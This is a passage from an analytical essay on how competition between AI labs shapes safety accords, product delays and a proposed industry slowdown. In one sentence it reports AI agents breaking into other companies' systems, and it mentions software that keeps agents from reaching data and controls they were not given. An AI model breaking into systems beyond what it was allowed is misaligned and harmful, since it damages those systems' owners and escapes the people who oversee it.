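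Amazon's absence soon mattered more. It released Ergo the day after the essays by Amodei, Altman and Brockman appeared. Signing the accord wouldn't have prevented the release. An agreement on pace would have had to include Amazon, because otherwise it could have caught up while the others waited.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the closest rivals, are a better test of how competition affects cooperation on safety. They compete for the same business customers and engineers, and for the technical lead. They have also tested each other's models, supplied most of the signatures on the July statement and given outside evaluators access before most of their competitors did. In forms of cooperation that require little sacrifice, they have done more than most companies that compete less directly.

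### What it cost them to sign

Almost none of the joint agreements required a company to delay a product. Sharing reports, publishing frameworks and hiring auditors take money and staff, but the delay they add to the earlier formula for the cost of waiting is close to zero. The Seoul commitments could in principle stop a release, but only at a limit each company sets for itself. Each measure that did cause a delay, such as OpenAI's in September and Anthropic's in November, was one company's decision, and no competitor promised to match it.

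According to Asianet Newsable, Microsoft released software in October that keeps AI agents from reaching data and controls they haven't been given, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia said they would use it. This cooperation, too, required no sacrifice, because Microsoft benefits when its competitors' agents run safely on Windows.

A company's signature on the accord is weak evidence that it supports slowing AI development. Nvidia signed, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips, while the accord's audits cost the company very little.

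The lack of a joint slowdown is not enough to show that rivalry is to blame, because such an agreement would also be legally risky and hard to verify. The companies' own explanations are stronger evidence. OpenAI reserved the right to change its safeguards because of what a competitor might release, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it isn't clearly ahead, and both wanted to control what evaluators publish. These decisions would make little sense for a company without close competitors.

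Competition for staff may have the opposite effect. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, though he has an obvious reason to believe this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in. The mechanism should work best for practices that employees can see, and there is no sign yet that it has made a competitor postpone a model.

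Politics explains much of what the agreements contain. The 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord came from the White House, and Europe's code accompanied a law. Amodei asked for evaluators and a slower pace, while the president wanted only self-regulation by the companies. The accord included outside checks but no slowdown.

Increased danger seems the best explanation for the timing. In February 2026 Anthropic decided it couldn't promise to stop while others kept going, but by September it was asking everyone to slow down, and in November it delayed its own model. Competition hadn't eased in those months, but agents had broken into other companies' systems and AI had begun to speed up its own development, the two reasons Amodei gave.

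Financial motives may also have helped. Some readers took his September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, Alberto notes, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic announced a delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, has a more plausible explanation. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so slowing down would save the laboratories billions and give investors a clearer path to profit. If he is right, a slowdown that every laboratory joined might cost them less than the race does, and the main losers would be the companies that sell them chips.
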